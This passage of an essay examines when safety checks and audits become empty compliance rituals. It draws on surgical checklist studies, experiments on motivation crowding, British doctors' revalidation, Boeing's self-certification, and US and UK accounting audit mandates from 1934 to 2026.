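A surgical checklist is a form of self-checking rather than an audit, because the surgical team uses it on its own work, with no independent examiner and no conclusion for outside readers. It is useful here because hospitals first tried it as an experiment and authorities later made it mandatory, so researchers could see whether a check that seemed to help in a few places still helped when everyone had to use it. They could also measure success by deaths, which do not depend on how well anyone fills in the form.

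Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item checklist, supported by the World Health Organization, in eight hospitals around the world. It was meant to improve communication in the surgical team and make care more consistent. Deaths and complications fell by statistically significant amounts after the hospitals introduced it. Enthusiasm followed quickly and, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Britain and Canada made checklists compulsory.

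Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined the adoption of surgical checklists across Ontario, Canada. They compared 109,341 patients from before the change with 106,360 from after it. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, lists this as the largest sample among its 13 studies. Deaths fell by 8.5 per cent, but *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes that the fall was not statistically significant. Complications did not fall significantly either.

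Ontario's surgeons may have turned the checklist into a ritual, but at least three other explanations fit the same numbers. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks, which is fraud or carelessness rather than ritual. The checklist may have less to offer in hospitals that already work to a high standard. Or the original trial, a before-and-after comparison, may have overstated the benefit. Ontario's result also does not prove that the checklist was useless. A fall of 8.5 per cent would be well worth having if it were real, and "not significant" means only that chance could have produced it.

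Results elsewhere are just as mixed. A 500-bed teaching hospital in Chile found almost 30 per cent lower odds of death after it adopted the WHO checklist. Its report, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact on perioperative morbidity and mortality in an academic medical center in Chile*, suggests that the checklist may expose institutions whose standards are not yet high, and acknowledges that the hospital itself had room to improve. The Brazilian study of heart surgery that cites the Ontario figure associated its own checklist with 62 per cent fewer deaths, though teams may be more likely to complete a checklist when an operation is going smoothly. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies, including an American one in which infections after bowel surgery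 fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent while the overall death rate hardly changed. That study tested seven specialties separately, and with that many comparisons one can easily show an improvement by chance.

Only someone in the operating theatre can tell a ritual from the alternatives. Observers in Colorado watched teams at work and found that compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, including Haynes, presented their South Carolina work at a conference in 2017. They argued from the uneven results that the checklist helps only if surgical teams change how they behave, and they offered the state's hospitals a voluntary twelve-part programme to bring that about. If they are right, a government can require the checklist but has to find another way to change behaviour. The Ontario figures are consistent with this view but do not confirm it.

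### Cases that strain the definition

A technician may fill in a daily inspection form carefully and truthfully even though nobody reads it. Whether this is a ritual depends on the form's purpose. The form works without a reader if it is meant to make her look at the machine, as a pilot's checklist makes him look at the controls, but not if it is meant to warn a manager. In the second case, she is still sincere because she believes that someone reads it, and the ritual is the manager's, who keeps requiring the form and ignores it. An investigator therefore has to say whose activity he is judging.

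Records kept for emergencies are a further complication. A maintenance log may go unopened for ten years, but after an accident it may be the most valuable document on the site. An unread record is therefore suspect only if nobody would consult it in the event it is kept for.

A ritual may also become useful. Suppose that engineers start holding a weekly safety meeting only because the auditor wants minutes, and for a year they say nothing of substance. Then a new colleague raises a real worry, somebody acts on it, and the others begin to raise theirs. By the third year, the meeting is no longer a ritual. Power describes the same drift in attitude when staff come to believe in their records, though he mostly expects it to do harm.

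Something like this may have happened in Australia. From the late 1990s, homes had to demonstrate "continuous improvement" to keep their accreditation. Braithwaite and colleagues found that much of what homes produced in response was ritual. They also judged, without a comparison group, that the requirement was beginning to bring real improvements, which they attributed mainly to professional pride.

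Compliance can also become a ritual, as when a team stops using a plan that once guided its work but keeps updating it for the inspector. Because the same activity can be a ritual at one time and not at another, critics who find empty meetings in the first year of a mandate have not yet shown that the law failed.

### Signs of a ritual

The most useful test of compliance is whether findings ever change a decision. A company takes its checks seriously if a bad result has at some point delayed a launch, redirected money or made a manager lose an argument. In 2019 an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian journal of commentary, reported that inspectors had failed 45 of the company Bupa's 72 nursing homes, found residents at "serious risk" in 22, and sanctioned 13. The inspectors had done real work, but going by press reports, their findings did not seem to have spurred management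 to act.

A clean record is harder to interpret, because a check that changes nothing may be a ritual or may have found nothing wrong. An investigator can tell which by planting faults and following what managers do about them. It also helps to ask beforehand what result would count as bad. If nobody can describe one, a good result carries no information, because no other result was possible. Changed decisions also need scrutiny. When an inspector in Indiana pointed out some uncovered food, the owner sacked the kitchen hand on the spot to try to avoid a bad report.

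How an organisation corrects a fault also helps distinguish compliance from ritual. New policies, extra signatures and refresher courses change the records, while a new guard on a machine or another nurse on the night shift changes the work. In a companion paper, "Audit masquerade", Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions that followed audits, and their subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment". Paper remedies are sometimes the right ones, for instance when staff did not know the rule. If the same fault returns after two or three such remedies, ignorance of the rule no longer explains it.

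A burst of work just before an inspection is a sign that the work is being done for the inspectors. In New South Wales in 1988, one home wrote care plans for 105 residents between a state inspection on a Friday and a federal one expected on the Monday. Braithwaite and colleagues saw homes bring in extra staff, pot plants and pets before announced visits. When they arrived half an hour early for a Sydney inspection, they found staff spraying the building with scent to cover the smell of urine. Unannounced visits make such preparation harder, though homes in America sometimes got a tip-off.

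An investigator can also check who uses a record. Carers who rely on a care plan can say what is in it and will complain if it disappears. An organisation could also stop producing a report for a month to find out who misses it. If the investigator doubts that staff are keeping honest records, he needs a measure they do not control. Researchers in American nursing homes put an invisible fluorescent mark on the knots of residents' restraints, which staff were supposed to untie every two hours, and later used a special lamp to check whether anyone had moved the knots. Most of the records of release were false.

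Any of these signs can itself become a compliance ritual. If auditors scored companies on how many decisions audit findings had changed, a company could change a few minor ones each year and keep a list. The signs are most reliable when the company does not know which ones the investigator will use.

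## Whether outside checks weaken the motives of staff

People who perform a check as a compliance ritual no longer care whether it does any good. Critics of audit often blame the auditor. They say staff used to check their work because they wanted it to be right, as Power's argument assumes, and lost interest once an outsider began checking it for them. Psychologists and economists have often tested whether outside control weakens people's motives, and their results conflict.

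### How control can change a motive

Motivation crowding occurs when outside control or payment changes people's own motives. It is called crowding out when those motives weaken and crowding in when they strengthen. The economist Bruno Frey developed the theory from work by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who hold that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Lundberg Hansen and Bøgh Andersen, in *Temporal Dynamics in Public Employee Regulation, Perceptions, and Motivation*, describe crowding out as a change in what people take to be the cause of their own behaviour. For example, a technician who repeats a doubtful test may see this as her own decision. If a rule then requires her to repeat every test and sign for it, she may start to see the rule as the reason. She would then have less motive of her own to take the same care in cases the rule does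 not cover.

Control can also offend people, who may take it as a sign of distrust. And it can stop careful work from showing that someone is conscientious. Colleagues who used to admire the technician for repeating her tests learn nothing about her character from the repeats when everyone has to do them.

The same rule can have the opposite effect if staff see it as support. A requirement to repeat tests may come with the time to do so, or show the technician that the public cares about work she had thought nobody noticed. Legal scholars who write about "expressive law" similarly argue that a law changes behaviour partly by showing people what society expects of them. How staff interpret a check may therefore matter as much as how strict it is.

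Much of this research concerns enjoyment of a task, which is only one reason for doing it well. An engineer might recheck a result because an error could kill someone, even if she doesn't enjoy rechecking, and that danger is the same whether or not an auditor is coming. Outside checks may therefore be less likely to weaken her motive than to weaken a teacher's enjoyment of teaching.

### The hidden costs of control

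The best-known experiment is *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). It paired participants as "principals" and "agents", roughly employers and workers. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decided how many points to give up, and the principal received two for each one. An entirely selfish agent would give up none.

Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could either leave the choice open or set a minimum at no cost. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Each agent stated what he would give with and without the minimum, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in both situations.

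| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

When the principal set a minimum of 5 points, the average agent gave half as much as without control. Most agents gave less when controlled, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 left the principal better off, because the extra points from selfish agents exceeded what the others withheld. A low minimum was the principal's worst choice, because it offended willing agents and drew little more from unwilling ones.

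Kosfeld and Falk also ran a version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum. Agents gave more than they did when a principal chose the same minimum, so much of the damage came from the principal's decision to control them. This matters for audit laws because a law that covers every firm in an industry singles none of them out, whereas a manager who sends auditors to one team does seem to accuse it.

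The experiment only distantly resembles an audit. The agents had no work to check and no records to improve, and a minimum prevents bad conduct, whereas an auditor only looks for it. Bengtsson and Engström (2014) point out in *The audit society and its enemies* that later researchers failed to reproduce some of the findings, but consider the mechanism plausible and consistent with other research.

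### Managers, taxpayers and teachers

Wei Shi, Brian Connelly and Robert Hoskisson looked for the same effect among top managers, using data from 1999 to 2012 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. PsyPost's *Strong external governance makes top managers more prone to cheat* (2016) reports that financial fraud was 36 per cent more likely where long-term institutional investors, who watch management closely, held 11.2 per cent of the shares rather than the average 4.5 per cent. Fraud was 37 per cent less likely at companies with one defence against takeover than at companies with none. When the share of securities analysts issuing buy or sell recommendations rose from 56 to 78.5 per cent, the likelihood of fraud rose by 82 per cent.

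The three researchers conclude that outside pressure takes away managers' own motives for behaving well. A simpler explanation is that investors, analysts and corporate raiders demand good results, and managers who cannot produce them have more reason to invent them. Honest and cynical managers would both feel that pressure. Closely watched companies may also be more likely to get caught. None of these outsiders verifies the manager's own controls, so the study is weak evidence about auditors.

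Tax inspectors are closer to auditors. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) followed about 7,500 self-employed Americans, most of them in effect very small businesses. Taxpayers whom inspectors charged extra tax reported an estimated 64 per cent more income the following year than they would have without an audit. Those whom inspectors cleared reported about 15 per cent less. Crowding out would explain this drop if honest taxpayers resented the suspicion. But some of those cleared may have been cheating already and learned that an inspector could miss it. Others may have thought that nobody would audit them again soon. A company that passes its first compulsory audit could draw the same lessons without any change in its staff's motives.

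There is better evidence that control can weaken honesty in areas it does not cover. *Intrinsic Motivation vs. Corruption?* (Lambsdorff, Grubiak and Werner, 2023) describes a study by Galeotti and colleagues in which a researcher asked passengers leaving public transport whether they had dropped a banknote. Passengers whose tickets had just been checked were more likely to claim money that was not theirs.

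The Danish study is useful because the rules changed during it. In 2010 Danish teachers had considerable freedom over their working hours, although they had to write a plan for every pupil. In 2013, after a dispute in which employers locked out about 67,000 teachers for 25 days, the government intervened with a law that tightened the rules on working hours from August 2014. An agreement in 2021 relaxed them somewhat. Lundberg Hansen and Bøgh Andersen analysed surveys from 2010, 2014 and 2023 that measured how much teachers enjoyed their work on a scale from 0 to 1.

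In all three years, teachers who saw the rules as supportive enjoyed their work more than colleagues who saw them as controlling. By 2023 the gap between the two extremes was about 0.19. But teachers who are unhappy for other reasons may also judge the rules more harshly. Following the same people over time partly addresses this problem. Among the 211 teachers with full answers in both 2014 and 2023, the estimate fell to 0.016, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. A modest effect is still possible, but one as large as the surveys first suggested looks unlikely.

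Teachers' average enjoyment fell by about 0.06 between 2010 and 2014, as crowding theory predicts. By 2023 it had fallen another 0.06, even though the rules had eased and the teachers knew it. Motivation may recover slowly once a rule has damaged it. If so, repealing a bad audit law would not quickly undo the harm. However, teachers also complained that schools were putting more children with difficulties into ordinary classes without the resources to help them, and a wider school reform was still in force. Nobody can separate these causes without a group of similar teachers who were not subject to the new rules.

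### Experiments in which control did little harm

The field study that most resembles an audit mandate did not find that outside checks weakened staff motives. Sida, the Swedish foreign aid agency, was giving $150–200 million a year to non-profit organisations under a system it described as "based on trust". Sweden's National Audit Office objected in 2008 that this invited corruption. The chair of the Swedish Red Cross replied that too much evaluation could "spread paralysis" among non-profit workers. Sida then asked Bengtsson and Engström whether its controls were already too strict, and they proposed an experiment.

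SNS's *How is motivation affected by increased control?* describes an experiment with slightly more than 120 organisations, including church and trade union groups and campaigners for fair trade and women's rights. At the beginning of the year, Sida warned a randomly chosen group that it would carry out a special audit of their accounts and that they might lose future funding if it found irregularities. The others received no warning. After the year ended, an accountant who did not know about the experiment reviewed every organisation's documents.

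Unsurprisingly, the threatened organisations justified their spending more carefully. They were also more likely to return unspent money, while the others spent almost exactly what they had received. To check whether lower spending meant that discouraged staff were doing less, Bengtsson and Engström had assistants search the media for each project without knowing which organisations Sida had warned. Local media mentioned the threatened organisations' projects significantly more often, especially where the organisation had also cut its spending.

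Since the audit was of the accounts, the improvement in publicity work is hard to explain as an effort to please the accountant. It looks more like stronger self-regulation, although media coverage is an imperfect measure of what a campaign achieves. The threatened organisations were also just as likely to apply for money the following year. *Control and efficiency in the nonprofit sector* (2011), the working paper on the experiment, adds that private donations did not fall and describes the findings as inconsistent with strong crowding out. Fear of losing money could still have outweighed a weak crowding-out effect. One year is also too short to show whether repeated audits made staff cynical.

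Bengtsson and Engström report that some of the most confident organisations welcomed the audit. Sida funds groups with opposed missions, such as Catholic organisations and campaigners for sexual rights, and an audit gave each a chance to prove its quality against its rivals. Good performers may generally have less reason to resent an audit, provided they expect the auditor to recognise good work.

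Lambsdorff and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in a laboratory experiment. One participant, playing a businessman, guessed the number of objects in a picture. Another, playing an official, judged whether the guess was good enough for a prize. Beforehand, the businessman received 20 talers (the experiment's currency) and could transfer any number of them to the official, who could accept or refuse the transfer. If she refused, she received 8 talers and he kept 12. They played 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. Nobody mentioned bribery, but a large transfer might persuade the official to award an undeserved prize, or to stop withholding a deserved one.

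The officials' own motivation to judge well affected their performance about ten times as much as the transfers did. When the researchers introduced punishment, officials accepted large transfers significantly less often, but their judgements did not improve. Some officials came to care less about judging well and let the transfers influence them more, but others became more conscientious, which kept average motivation strong. The punishment was for corruption and left officials free to judge the guesses as they saw fit, so an auditor who dictates how staff do their work might do more harm.

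How people respond to a control also seems to depend on who gains from it. Lambsdorff and colleagues cite experiments by Nosenzo and colleagues in which punishment reduced good behaviour when the punisher profited, but increased it when others benefited. Staff may therefore react worse to an audit if they think it exists to earn fees for the auditor than if they think it protects the public.

### British doctors and revalidation

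Medicine is a good test of the claim that control damages professional motives, because doctors had strong norms and considerable independence before their regulator began checking them regularly. Before 2012, British doctors normally kept the right to practise unless a complaint or serious failure brought them to the attention of the General Medical Council (GMC). Many already had annual appraisals, but how seriously people took them varied by employer.

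Revalidation, which began in December 2012, requires all licensed doctors to show that they are up to date and fit to practise. According to the University of Plymouth, it runs in five-year cycles of annual appraisals and includes feedback from colleagues and patients. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reports that doctors collect six types of supporting information, reflect on them and discuss them with an appraiser. The appraiser is usually another doctor, so revalidation is less independent than a financial audit, but it is still imposed from outside.

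The GMC commissioned a three-year evaluation from a research group called UMbRELLA, which asked, among other things, whether revalidation was promoting professionalism. More than 26,000 doctors answered its survey, a response rate of 16 per cent, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016). The GMC's *Shaping the future of medical revalidation interim report* reports that 90.3 per cent of these doctors had been appraised at some point, and 95.4 per cent of that group in the past year; this works out to about 86 per cent of all respondents.

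The effect on their work was smaller. Pulse reported that 42 per cent had changed their practice because of their latest appraisal, rising to about half of those under 50. Fewer than half agreed that appraisal was an effective way to improve clinical practice. The GMC presented the 42 per cent as a success, and it is quite high for one appraisal, but the doctors were describing their own behaviour, and the changes were not necessarily improvements. Some of them would also have learned as much from a voluntary appraisal.

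The final report, in 2018, was less favourable, concluding that revalidation "provides a means to document practice but may not necessarily improve professional practice". MDDUS's *GMC updates revalidation guidance to address concerns* notes that only a "significant minority" of doctors reported changing their clinical practice, behaviour or learning after their latest appraisal. The evaluators thought reflection essential to any change, but the University of Plymouth says that doctors often treated it as something to produce for the appraisal and did not necessarily continue afterwards. Power described a similar conversion of private self-criticism into a record. It would count as crowding out only if the doctors had reflected more, or better, before they had to write their reflections down, and the survey could not establish that.

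Revalidation brought most doctors into a formal system, and responsible officers, the senior doctors who run it locally, said it had strengthened their organisations' oversight. But the GMC's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* reports that women, younger doctors and doctors from ethnic minorities were more likely to have their revalidation deferred. A doctor who suspects the process is unfair to her has another reason to see it as control.

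None of this shows that British doctors became less conscientious after 2012. Nobody had taken a comparable measure of their motives beforehand, and the whole profession entered the scheme, which left no control group of British doctors. The safest reading is that revalidation made appraisal nearly universal and led some doctors to change how they worked, while many others produced the paperwork and carried on as before.

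### From one person to an organisation

An audited organisation may check its work just as well even if control weakens an individual's motives. An audit law applies to the company, and most employees experience it through their managers. One manager may use the auditor's questions to find out what staff need, while another uses them to assign blame, so two firms under the same law could see opposite effects on motivation. Managers can also make up for lost enthusiasm with pay, training or extra staff, options that the principals in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment did not have.

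The effect of an audit also depends on how an organisation combines its people's work. Suppose two engineers independently check every design and each misses 20 of every 100 faults. Together they miss 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If an audit discourages both, so that each misses 30, together they miss 9. If it discourages one but makes the other more alert, so that they miss 30 and 10, together they miss only 3, even though the average is still 20. The effect can therefore depend more on which engineers react well or badly than on the average reaction, especially where one person has the power to stop a launch.

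Audits may also change motives more slowly, through staff turnover, if people who dislike being audited leave and their replacements are more comfortable with forms. The Swedish organisations' willingness to reapply for money is mildly reassuring, but an organisation that needs a grant may reapply even if its most dedicated workers have left. A survey of the remaining staff would miss this loss because it would exclude the people who minded the audits most.

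### Pressure without an audit

The critics also assume that staff can act on their own motives when no auditor is present. Managers at a business, including an AI company racing to release models, may press staff to finish on time and within budget. That pressure can be strong, as it was at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

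The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised employees of a manufacturer certify on its behalf that an aircraft meets the safety rules. According to a figure widely cited after the crashes, Boeing's staff did 96 per cent of the certifying. These engineers once reported directly to the FAA, but under a newer arrangement they reported to Boeing managers. In 2020 the House transportation committee published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the authorised staff who replied, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it.

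These figures suggest that employees are not free to follow their consciences just because their company's safety checks are left to them. They do not show that the engineers had stopped caring, since an engineer who calls the pressure "undue" still has a standard of her own. But she may suffer for acting on it, and over time she may lose the habit of objecting. The survey has no comparison with the earlier arrangement or with a manufacturer that the FAA supervised more closely, so it cannot show how much of the pressure came from self-certification.

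An outside auditor could help such an engineer when she objects. A manager who can overrule her privately may hesitate if he has to explain his decision to an auditor, and she can argue that fixing the fault now will cost less than having the auditor find it. The audit would then give her existing motive more influence without making it stronger. The Swedish organisations that welcomed scrutiny make this plausible, but they were seeking an advantage over rivals, and their example does not show that safety staff win more arguments with their own managers. Showing that would require counting the objections staff raised, and how many changed a decision, before and after an audit began.

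An audit's effect on staff motives also depends on whom the auditor talks to. An auditor who hears only from management and reads only the final file may never learn that an engineer objected, and his approval gives her manager another argument against her. If he interviews her in private and the company cannot punish her for what she says, she has an ally her manager cannot ignore.

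## What compulsory audit did in accounting: 1934, 2002 and 2004

Experiments on motives tend to be short and small, but accounting has a longer record because governments have imposed audits on thousands of companies at once, and have sometimes removed the requirement later. The United States made audits compulsory for companies on its stock exchanges in 1934 and put auditors under public inspection in 2002. In 2004, Britain let many small companies choose whether to have an audit.

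### 1934: a mandate that most companies already met

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress wanted investors to have more reliable accounts. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies publish audited figures when they offered new securities on an exchange, and let investors sue a negligent auditor. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which within months required exchange-listed companies to have their annual reports audited. The requirement did not apply to railways, which federal examiners had inspected since 1906, or to companies whose shares traded through dealers ("over the counter").

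*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined what the mandate added, using software to find auditors' statements in old annual reports from 1,528 companies. Fewer than 30 per cent of companies had an audit in 1900. About 80 per cent had one by 1933, before any federal mandate was in force.

The average audit rate after 1934 was 15.6 percentage points higher than the average before it. But the rate had been rising for decades, and when the researchers allowed for that trend, the increase fell to about 4.5 points. They also compared companies under the mandate with companies outside it. Audit rates rose 5.7 points more among exchange-listed companies than among over-the-counter companies, and 7.9 points more than among transport companies. Neither difference was statistically significant. The mandate therefore added at most about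 8 points, and possibly nothing.

Companies had good reasons to pay for an audit before the law required it. Those that needed investors' money could attract it more easily with audited figures, and in 1932 the New York Stock Exchange had begun asking newly listed companies for yearly audits. Companies seem to have chosen their auditors with some care, preferring firms that had offices nearby, knew the industry, and had many clients and so depended less on any one of them. These qualities mattered somewhat more before the mandate than after it, although the difference was not always significant. An auditor's credibility with investors matters more to a company that buys an audit to persuade them than to one that only wants to obey the law.

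Auditors' statements became about 49 per cent longer and much more alike. Auditors had often certified a company's financial position, but now they more often gave an opinion on whether it had followed accepted accounting principles. They took about as long as before to sign off the accounts, and the number of certified accountants per company rose no faster than its trend, so the longer statements probably did not reflect much more work.

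The wording had started to change before the mandate, though a critic of audit could see the change as the start of a ritual in which compliance replaced the question investors cared about. In 1932 the New York case *Ultramares v. Touche* exposed auditors to claims from outsiders for gross negligence, which gave them a strong reason to promise less. The stock exchange and the accountants' institute published a standard form of words in January 1934, months before the Act. Statements for over-the-counter companies changed in much the same way, though the mandate did not cover them. Fear of lawsuits and the profession's own drafting explain the new wording better than compulsion does. Fear of further regulation may also have contributed, in which case the law had some influence before it was passed.

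Investors showed little reaction. Bourveau and colleagues compared companies that the mandate had forced into an audit with companies that already had one, and found no significant difference in how their market value or liquidity (how easily investors could trade the shares) changed. They found weak evidence that liquidity improved relative to companies that never had an audit. Comparing companies this way would miss any benefit that all listed companies shared, such as greater trust in the whole exchange. The researchers looked for such a benefit by comparing the exchanges with the over-the-counter market and found only slight signs of one. However, they cite Binz and Graham (2020), who found that share prices reacted more strongly to profit announcements after the SEC was created.

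*Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (2025), published four years after an earlier version, describes early regulation as mostly codifying what companies and accountants already did. That conclusion is about audits and markets. Old annual reports cannot show whether a company's bookkeepers checked their entries more or less carefully because an auditor was coming.

The 1934 law also left the accounting profession's self-regulation in place. Lawmakers had considered using federal auditors, or at least licensing private ones, but leading accountants persuaded them that the profession had the expertise and could do the job more cheaply. The SEC had the power to set auditing standards but hardly used it. It took more interest after 1938, when a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light, but accountants continued to supervise one another for six more decades.

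### 2002: public inspection of the auditors

In the early 2000s the energy company Enron and several others collapsed after accounting scandals that their auditors had missed or tolerated. *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* (Williams, 2021) lists many bodies that had tried to control auditors by then, including the profession's own institute, the SEC, Congress and companies' outside directors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which brought the auditors' own self-regulation under outside checks.

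The old system was peer review, in which one accounting firm inspected another. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) describes the two systems in detail.

| | Peer review | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Another accounting firm | Staff of a public board that the SEC oversees |
| Who pays | The profession | Mainly the companies whose accounts the firms audit |
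| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, every three years for the rest |
| Main weakness or strength | Doubtful independence and weak enforcement | Wide power to impose penalties |

PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. If they find a gap, the firm can respond. If its answer does not satisfy them, the finding goes into a public report that does not name the client. The firm then has to do the missing work and change how it carries out later audits.

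Inspectors also examine the firm's quality control, which is its own system for keeping audits up to standard. The board keeps any criticisms of quality control secret if the firm addresses them within twelve months, and publishes them if it does not. The threat of publicity is meant to make firms repair their self-regulation. All of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) received such criticisms after the first, limited inspections in 2003.

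DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors, each with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients, stopped auditing such companies after the Act. Compared with the small auditors that stayed, they were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the board's rules, and their reports from peer reviewers and inspectors were worse on average. After switching auditors, their former clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, which warns that a company may not survive.

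DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspection raised quality by driving out poor auditors. If so, average quality could rise without any auditor changing how he worked. Peer reviewers also appear to have recognised some of the weak firms, since their reports are part of the evidence that those firms were weak, but peer review seems to have lacked a way to attach consequences to a bad report. However, the Act raised the cost of auditing listed companies in other ways, so some firms may have left for reasons other than inspection. A new auditor may also issue more warnings because he doesn't know the client and wants to protect himself.

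### Whether investors trusted the accounts more

Gipper and colleagues studied the firms that stayed, using investors' reactions to profit announcements as their measure. A company's share price moves when it announces profits above or below the forecast. Investors who trust the accounts should react more strongly to the same surprise because they are more confident that it is real. The researchers compared price movements over the three days around each announcement for 4,289 companies with American auditors and 579 foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board had not yet inspected.

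Before inspections began, a profit surprise of 1 per cent moved the share price of the American companies by about 3.7 per cent. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4 per cent, an increase of roughly a fifth beyond any change among the foreign companies. That is about as large as the fall in credibility after a major accounting scandal. The increase was unclear at the end of the first limited inspections and became clear only after the full inspections that began in 2004, as one would expect if inspection caused it.

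The increase in credibility could also have come from Enron's fall, which made investors wary and companies more careful, or from the same Act's requirement that many companies have outside audits of their internal controls. The researchers tested both explanations. The increase was even stronger among companies exempt from the internal control audits. It was no greater among companies that had been clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although they had the most reason to reassure investors. The board also phased in inspections of small auditors over three years, so the researchers could compare American companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors had not yet been. Credibility rose as the inspections took place. These checks make it hard to attribute the whole effect to the scandals or to the rest of the Act.

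The study still measures what investors believed. Share prices would respond the same way whether inspection had improved audits or only convinced investors that it had. Gipper and colleagues therefore cite separate evidence that auditors changed their work, including DeFond and Lennox's (2017) finding that inspections improved the audits of internal controls. Gipper had been a research fellow at the board and Leuz an economic adviser to it, though the board disclaims responsibility for their views.

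Inspection frequency may also matter. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares the clients of small and midsize accounting firms and reports higher audit quality and higher fees where the firm was inspected every year rather than every three years. The result held in a check on how closely auditors and clients were matched, but the firms inspected yearly have more listed clients and may be better auditors for that reason.

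### Auditors who write for the inspector

Critics say that the inspected auditors responded much as Power would expect. A common complaint is that auditors now spend more hours on documentation, which costs money and does little to improve the accounts. Glover and colleagues (2009), quoted by Gipper and colleagues, called the board's inspection approach "inefficient and dysfunctional".

The complaint is plausible because inspectors usually arrive after the audit is over and rely heavily on the file. One auditor might spend an afternoon persuading a finance director to drop an inflated figure, and write down only that the figure changed. A colleague might fill in a forty-item checklist on an account that nobody doubted, and the checklist will look better to the inspector. When inspectors report that an auditor lacked evidence, the auditor may not have done the work, or may have done it without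 recording it.

The findings on credibility count against the harshest criticism, that compulsory audit produced only paperwork, because investors would then have had little reason to trust profit announcements more. The findings are consistent with a milder criticism, that audits improved but auditors also wrote a lot that nobody needed. No one has measured how much of auditors' time goes to useful work and how much to unneeded paperwork.

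The Act also affected organisations it did not cover. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* describes research which found that private companies reduced their use of independently checked accounts in bank financing by 12 per cent, and that the growth rate of non-profit organisations' audit fees more than doubled. The private companies had mostly paid for these checks because they or their banks wanted them. So a law that tightened compulsory audit also discouraged some voluntary checking elsewhere, which a study of listed companies alone would miss.

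Since 2025, the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and had it reduce its staff. The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

Inspection results improved sharply in the same period. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), inspectors found serious gaps in evidence in 26 per cent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5. The author calculates that the odds of chance alone producing the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 are about 1 in 14,000.

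Either the auditors became much better in a year or the inspectors found less of what was wrong, and the author suspects the second. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and the board published no study of the improvement, though it had done so the year before. Firms may also challenge a draft report before publication, and the final reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, which might mean that some findings were removed after firms objected. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. His inference may well be wrong, but outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because they see only the inspectors' findings and have no independent count of bad audits.

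The board is also changing what inspectors look at. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined an overhaul in June 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). On 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the board's rule on quality control. According to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, inspectors will focus less on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. This is close to what Power called systems audit. It could cut wasteful paperwork in individual audits. But a firm can have a well-designed system on paper and still carry out poor audits, which inspectors will find harder to notice if they read fewer files.

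### 2004: Britain lets small companies opt out

Lifting an audit mandate can be as informative as imposing one, because outsiders cannot tell which companies want an audit when all of them must have one. In 2004 Britain raised the size below which a private company could go without an audit, and companies that had never had a choice showed by their decisions whether they wanted one.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used the change to study credit ratings. Lennox summarises the study in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore, which was considering a similar exemption. Of 5,139 companies, 3,440 (67 per cent) kept the audit in the first year and 1,699 dropped it. Those that kept it received better credit ratings, and those that dropped it received worse ones.

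The companies that kept their audits were audited in both 2003 and 2004, so the ratings agencies had no more assurance about their accounts than before. The two researchers also allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. They attribute these companies' upgrades to their having shown that they would submit to an audit when nobody made them, which economists call a signal. The downgrades are harder to interpret, because the companies that dropped their audits gave a bad signal and also lost the assurance an audit provides.

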